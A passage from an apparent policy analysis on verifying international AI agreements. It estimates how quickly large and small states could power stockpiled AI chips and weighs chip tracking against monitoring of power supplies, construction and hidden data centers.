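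Sound is a somewhat better clue, because transformers hum at twice the grid's frequency. A listening device would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers of them, usually inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometers from the coast. It would also pick up the same hum from ships, wind farms and pumping stations. An underwater drone with sonar could identify the capsules, but Teague and colleagues think the agreement would need to allow such surveys.

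Construction would be much more visible than operation. Only about 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables this project would need. Most of these ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can detect a ship that stops doing so. The capsules resemble submarine hulls, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, mostly in known shipyards that satellites already watch.

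Repairs would bring ships back to the site. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and technicians have to fix many faults in such clusters in person. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state is more likely to put a secret data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building. They expect such sites to be easier to build unnoticed, though easier to find once they are running.

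### Chips or power

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips rather than on finding secret data centers. They worry that a state could split a training run among many sites, for example 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, about as much as 5,500 American homes, and they consider that too little to be a useful sign. That figure covers only the servers. With cooling and networking, each site would need 9 or 10 MW, close to the smallest site that Clymer's classifier found. Training across sites so far apart would need methods that nobody has demonstrated at that scale.

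The computing that new chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6 times each year, so a new cluster of a given capability needs half the power about every 18 months. This makes power use a weaker sign of a hidden fleet if the chips are newly made. The trend does not affect a stockpile that an agreement has frozen, because an H100 in storage does not become more efficient.

They also argue that inspecting every large data center would be far harder than monitoring the fewer than 20 factories that make advanced AI chips. AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' electricity use when they wrote, so inspectors would have to visit many sites with no AI chips, including some that run classified government networks.

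But tracking works only for chips that are on the register. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data on 20.2 million AI chips, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.12 million were in China, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller firms or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace most of the rest, but think that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

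Export controls show that tracking can fail in practice. Besides the large-scale smuggling that Epoch AI estimated, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The purchases were small, but the buyers were public institutions and the evidence was in government records, which suggests weak enforcement rather than a well-hidden trade. Tracking would probably work better under a treaty in which Chinese officials helped with it.

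A hidden stockpile is one that tracking has already missed, so signs of a power supply are among the few clues left. They also come at the right time, when a state moves from holding chips to using them. For a declared stockpile, a camera in the warehouse would give an earlier warning, because it would show the chips leaving before any generator started.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data center construction. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares such combinations to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. If chip tracking missed 30 percent of hidden fleets and a search for their power supply missed 40 percent, the two together would miss 12 percent, provided their failures were independent.

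False alarms are also a problem. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a scenario in which American officials see China stockpiling chips, conclude that it is racing ahead and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. A new substation or a row of turbines is just as easy to misread. If the agreement allows inspections at short notice, a false alarm leads only to a visit. Without them, a government has to either ignore the sign or act on a guess.

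The two failures are also not fully independent, because both methods are weakest for small fleets. Ten thousand H100s are about 0.05 percent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, so a register could easily miss them, and their 19 MW is an ordinary load for a paper mill. The chance that both methods miss a fleet that size would be higher than the product of the two miss rates.

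## Working out the activation time for three sizes of stockpile

If other governments notice a state building a new power supply, they have only as much warning time as the state still needs to finish the work. That time depends on the number of chips and the kind of state. The cases below are a large state with surplus power, like China; a large state with a strained grid, like the United States; and a small state that imports its transformers, generators and chillers.

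In every case the government decides on day one to run the chips, uses emergency powers and does not slow the work to keep it secret. It has stored its chips in complete servers with their network equipment, but it has not prepared any halls, transformers or generators.

### The inputs

Ten thousand H100s need 19 MW of facility power, 100,000 need 190 MW and a million need 1.9 GW. Newer GB200-class chips need 25 MW, 250 MW and 2.5 GW for the same numbers of chips. We can check the H100 figures against Meta's largest Llama 3 run, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts at 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s at a 27 MW site. That is 1.7 kW per chip, 11 percent below the 1.9 kW in the formula.

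In the next table, "measured" means that someone metered the figure, "reported" that a company, official or researcher published it, and "assumed" that it is a judgment.

| Input | Value | Section | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, rated power | 10.2 kW | Converting a chip count into megawatts | reported |
| H100 server, highest draw in training | 8.4 kW | Converting a chip count into megawatts | measured |
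| Peak PUE | 1.2–1.4 | Converting a chip count into megawatts | assumed |
| 100,000 H100s in an existing factory (xAI) | 122 days | Using sites that already have power | reported |
| First 20 MW at a converted mine (TeraWulf) | 7–9 months | Using sites that already have power | reported |
| 100 MW mine, cooling equipment in storage | 3–6 months | Using sites that already have power | assumed |
| 100–200 MW connection beside a strong substation | 3–6 months | Waiting for a new grid connection | assumed |
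| 200 MW gas plant, engines in hand | 3–10 months | Building gas turbines, engines and fuel cells on site | assumed |
| 200 MW gas plant, engines on order | 15–24 months | Building gas turbines, engines and fuel cells on site | assumed |
| Mobile turbines reaching one site (xAI) | 405 MW in 4 weeks | Bringing in mobile and emergency generators | reported |

### Why sources add and steps do not

A state can convert a mine in one province while it connects a new site in another, so the megawatts from the two add up. At a single site, most steps depend on earlier ones. Crews cannot test a gas engine before the pipeline reaches it, or put the servers under load before the cooling works. Suppose a gas plant takes eight months, the hall takes six, and installing and testing the servers takes one more. Crews can build the plant and the hall at the same time, so the site can start after nine months.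 Adding all three times would overstate this as fifteen months, and counting only the gas plant would understate it as eight.

Adding up the sources of power overstates the total when two of them need the same equipment. A mobile turbine at a bitcoin mine adds nothing if the mine's transformers are already fully loaded, and two projects waiting for the same chillers cannot both have them. Each site therefore counts only for as much power as its most limited part can handle.

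### Megawatts over three years

The table includes only power that has a hall, transformers and cooling. All the megawatt figures are assumptions. Their timing is based on the inputs above, and their size on a judgment about how many sites a government could work on at once.

| Source (MW) | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Large state, surplus power** | | | | | |
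| Existing data halls | 40 | 150 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Converted mines and factories | 0 | 0 | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| New grid connections | 0 | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| On-site gas plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Mobile and diesel generators | 0 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 40 | 200 | 800 | 3,000 | 9,800 |
| **Large state, strained grid** | | | | | |
| Existing data halls | 20 | 60 | 150 | 400 | 600 |
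| Converted mines and factories | 0 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| New grid connections | 0 | 0 | 50 | 200 | 2,000 |
| On-site gas plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 1,800 |
| Mobile and diesel generators | 0 | 40 | 150 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Total | 20 | 100 | 450 | 1,800 | 7,400 |
| **Small state, imported equipment** | | | | | |
| Existing data halls | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Converted mines and factories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
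| New grid connections | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| On-site gas plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Mobile and diesel generators | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 5 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 250 |

The table leaves out declared AI data centers because their chips are already running. It also leaves out naval reactors. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s, but very few navies have one to spare.

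The surplus state's 3 GW after a year is slightly less than the 3.5 GW increase in Chinese data centers' average load in 2026. Its 5 GW of new connections after three years is less than half of the 11 GW a year implied by the NEA's forecast for computing.

The strained state's 600 MW from mobile generators is about a third of what xAI gathered at Southaven in under a year. It is lower because halls and cooling arrive more slowly than trailers, and most of the trailers are already in use elsewhere. The strained state's figure for mines and factories may be too low, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite single American mining sites of up to 500 MW. The state could also put chips beside old power stations. *Establishing Special Compute Zones* counts 74 American coal plants, totaling 35 GW, due to retire by the end of 2029. Four of average size could supply a million H100s, though the chips would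 need new halls.

### The resulting times

The next table gives the month when each state's total reaches the power its chips need, assuming the total rises steadily between the dates above. The GB200 column leaves out existing halls because most of them cannot supply or cool a 120 kW rack.

| State | Accelerators | H100s | GB200-class | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus power | 10,000 | under 1 month | 2 months | installing servers |
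| Surplus power | 100,000 | 3 months | 5 months | fitting out enough halls |
| Surplus power | 1,000,000 | 9 months | 14 months | building halls and substations |
| Strained grid | 10,000 | 1 month | 2 months | emptying a working hall |
| Strained grid | 100,000 | 4 months | 5 months | cooling and buildings for mobile power |
| Strained grid | 1,000,000 | 12 months | 17 months | large transformers and gas plants |
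| Small importer | 10,000 | 3 months | 6 months | finding generators and chillers |
| Small importer | 100,000 | 28 months | over 3 years | delivery of transformers and engines |
| Small importer | 1,000,000 | over 3 years | over 3 years | building power stations |

The calculated activation time for 100,000 chips in the strained state is close to the 122 days that xAI took in Memphis. The small state's 28 months falls between the 22 and 40 months that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for the United Arab Emirates and South Korea.

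Errors in the megawatt figures matter more for large fleets. If every figure for the strained state were twice as high, 100,000 H100s would be running after three months. If every figure were half as high, they would be running after a little over five. For a million H100s, the same errors would change the time to between 8 and 21 months.

These times assume the chips run at many sites rather than in one large cluster. The surplus state's 200 MW after three months would be spread over perhaps a dozen halls, but ordinary training methods need one fast network. If the 40 MW it had after the first month were all at one site, a 10^26 FLOP run there would take 79 days and finish before the end of the fourth month. A million H100s at one site would need about 2 GW, roughly what *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects the world's largest AI machine will draw in 2028. A state would more likely split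 that fleet and use most of it for experiments and running finished models.

At 100,000 chips, the surplus state's one-month lead over the strained one comes mainly from its empty halls, not its extra generation.

### A state that prepared in advance

If the government had already built 200 MW of empty halls with cooling and a live grid connection, it would still have to install 12,500 eight-chip servers. At an assumed 500 servers a day, that takes 25 days, and an assumed week of testing brings the total to about a month in any of the three states. The times in the table are for 100,000 H100s, and all of them are assumed.

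| Ready beforehand | Surplus power | Strained grid | Small importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 months | 4 months | 28 months |
| Transformers, switchgear and chillers in storage | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Empty powered halls | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Powered halls with the servers already in place | days | days | days |

Preparation shortens activation by two or three months for a large state and by more than two years for a small one. Stored equipment alone gives the small state most of that saving, provided its grid has 190 MW to spare. Once the chips are on, a 10^26 FLOP run would take another 17 days, so a state with empty powered halls could break out in a total of about seven weeks.

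The halls would cost around $1.9 billion at the price implied by Galaxy's conversion in Texas, and the state would have to start building them at least a year before it needed them. Satellites could see the cleared land, the substation and the 75 to 100 large chillers. Once the halls were built, the utility would have a customer with a 190 MW contract that used almost no electricity. The building would look like any other data center from outside, but a thermal camera would show that its cooling units were idle.

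China already has many empty halls, so finding one would not prove cheating. The register in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers only chips and the links between them, so a government could build powered, empty halls and still comply fully. The draft's definition of "AI hardware" already includes power supplies and cooling equipment, and negotiators could extend the register to cover them too. Inspectors would then have a list of large empty sites years before any chips left a warehouse.

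### Published estimates

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses actual building times, which include the wait for power. Finke considers a country outside an agreement that has just obtained enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a site for them. In Epoch AI's data, the building time is 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site and about 4 months for the fastest frontier site so far. Based on these times, Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before withdrawing.

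Both figures match the strained state's times for a million and for 100,000 H100s. The four-month match is weak support, because that record is presumably xAI's Memphis site, which the estimate above is also based on. Finke's notice period must also be no longer than the time the rival needs, or the agreement would still bind members while the rival trained. A rival using existing halls could have 10,000 H100s running within a month, so four months' notice would be too long if the limit were as low as 10^24 FLOP. Finke, however, has in mind a limit near the size of today's largest runs.

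Limits on electricity can also change the results of models that leave them out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats chips, data centers and electricity as a single quantity, compute, which doubles every six months even during a pause. A country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start, but only 5.74 months after two years. Voluntary cooperation breaks down in month 18.9, when the time left to respond falls below 6.89 months. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not a forecast.

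If the cheating country's chips were in storage and took four months to power, its 5.74 months would become nearly ten, and the agreement would last longer. But Gan subtracts the responding country's delay from the time it has, so if that country's chips were in storage too, it would lose the same four months and the gain would disappear. An agreement that switches chips off therefore gives a country more time only if it can restart its chips faster than its rival.

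The AI Futures Project estimated the time to a later point, when a project reaches an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander reports its calculation that a project with the hidden 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade. Even a year's wait for power would be a small part of that. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that an American state-led project could train a 2 × 10^29 FLOP model by the end of 2027. It finds that pooling the country's computing under one organization would by itself bring progress forward by about a year. Most of those pooled chips would already have power, so a country with many running chips would have less reason to use a stockpile.

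### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time for 100,000 H100s. The times are in months, and all of them are assumed.

| Change | Surplus power | Strained grid | Small importer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 28 |
| Only 20,000 chips have to run | 1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Imports blocked | 3 | 4 | never, stalls near 50 MW |
| No halls or power taken from other users | 3 | 6 | over 36 |
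| Peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4 | 2.7 instead of 3 | 3.6 instead of 3.9 | 25 instead of 29 |

The number of chips that must run ranks first because it changes the result in all three states. Running fewer chips can let a state start sooner, but the longer run can cancel out the time saved. In the strained state, 20,000 H100s would start more than two months earlier but take 83 days instead of 17 to complete a 10^26 FLOP run, so the model would be ready at about the same time. By contrast, the small state would finish after about eight months instead of more than two years.

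Waiting for the full power supply is an even worse choice for the small state if training methods keep improving. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate it would fall elevenfold over 28 months, so by the time there was power for all the chips, a tenth of them could do the original job. An agreement that restricted research on training methods would slow this decline.

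Blocked imports rank second. They determine the outcome for a small state but hardly affect a large one in the first year, because a large state can take transformers and chillers from other projects. The government's readiness to take halls and power from other users comes third and matters most where few halls are empty. PUE comes last and changes the large states' results by about a week.

### Mistakes that distort the result

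The largest error is to treat a commercial waiting time as the minimum time the work takes. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, an American site on grid power needs 42 months to reach 100 MW. In the estimate above, the strained state reaches 100 MW in three months because it takes over finished halls and ignores the queue.

Not every government could match the fastest build, which xAI completed in Memphis in 122 days. A small state would have to import nearly all of the equipment.

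Other errors come from what the analyst counts. If the analyst assumes that all of a million H100s must run when the first 10,000 would be enough, the estimated wait in the strained state rises from one month to a year. An analyst who starts counting only when construction becomes visible leaves out the months the state spent ordering transformers, emptying halls or signing a power contract. Analysts can also confuse H100-equivalents with physical H100s, or a national power surplus with the power available at one substation.
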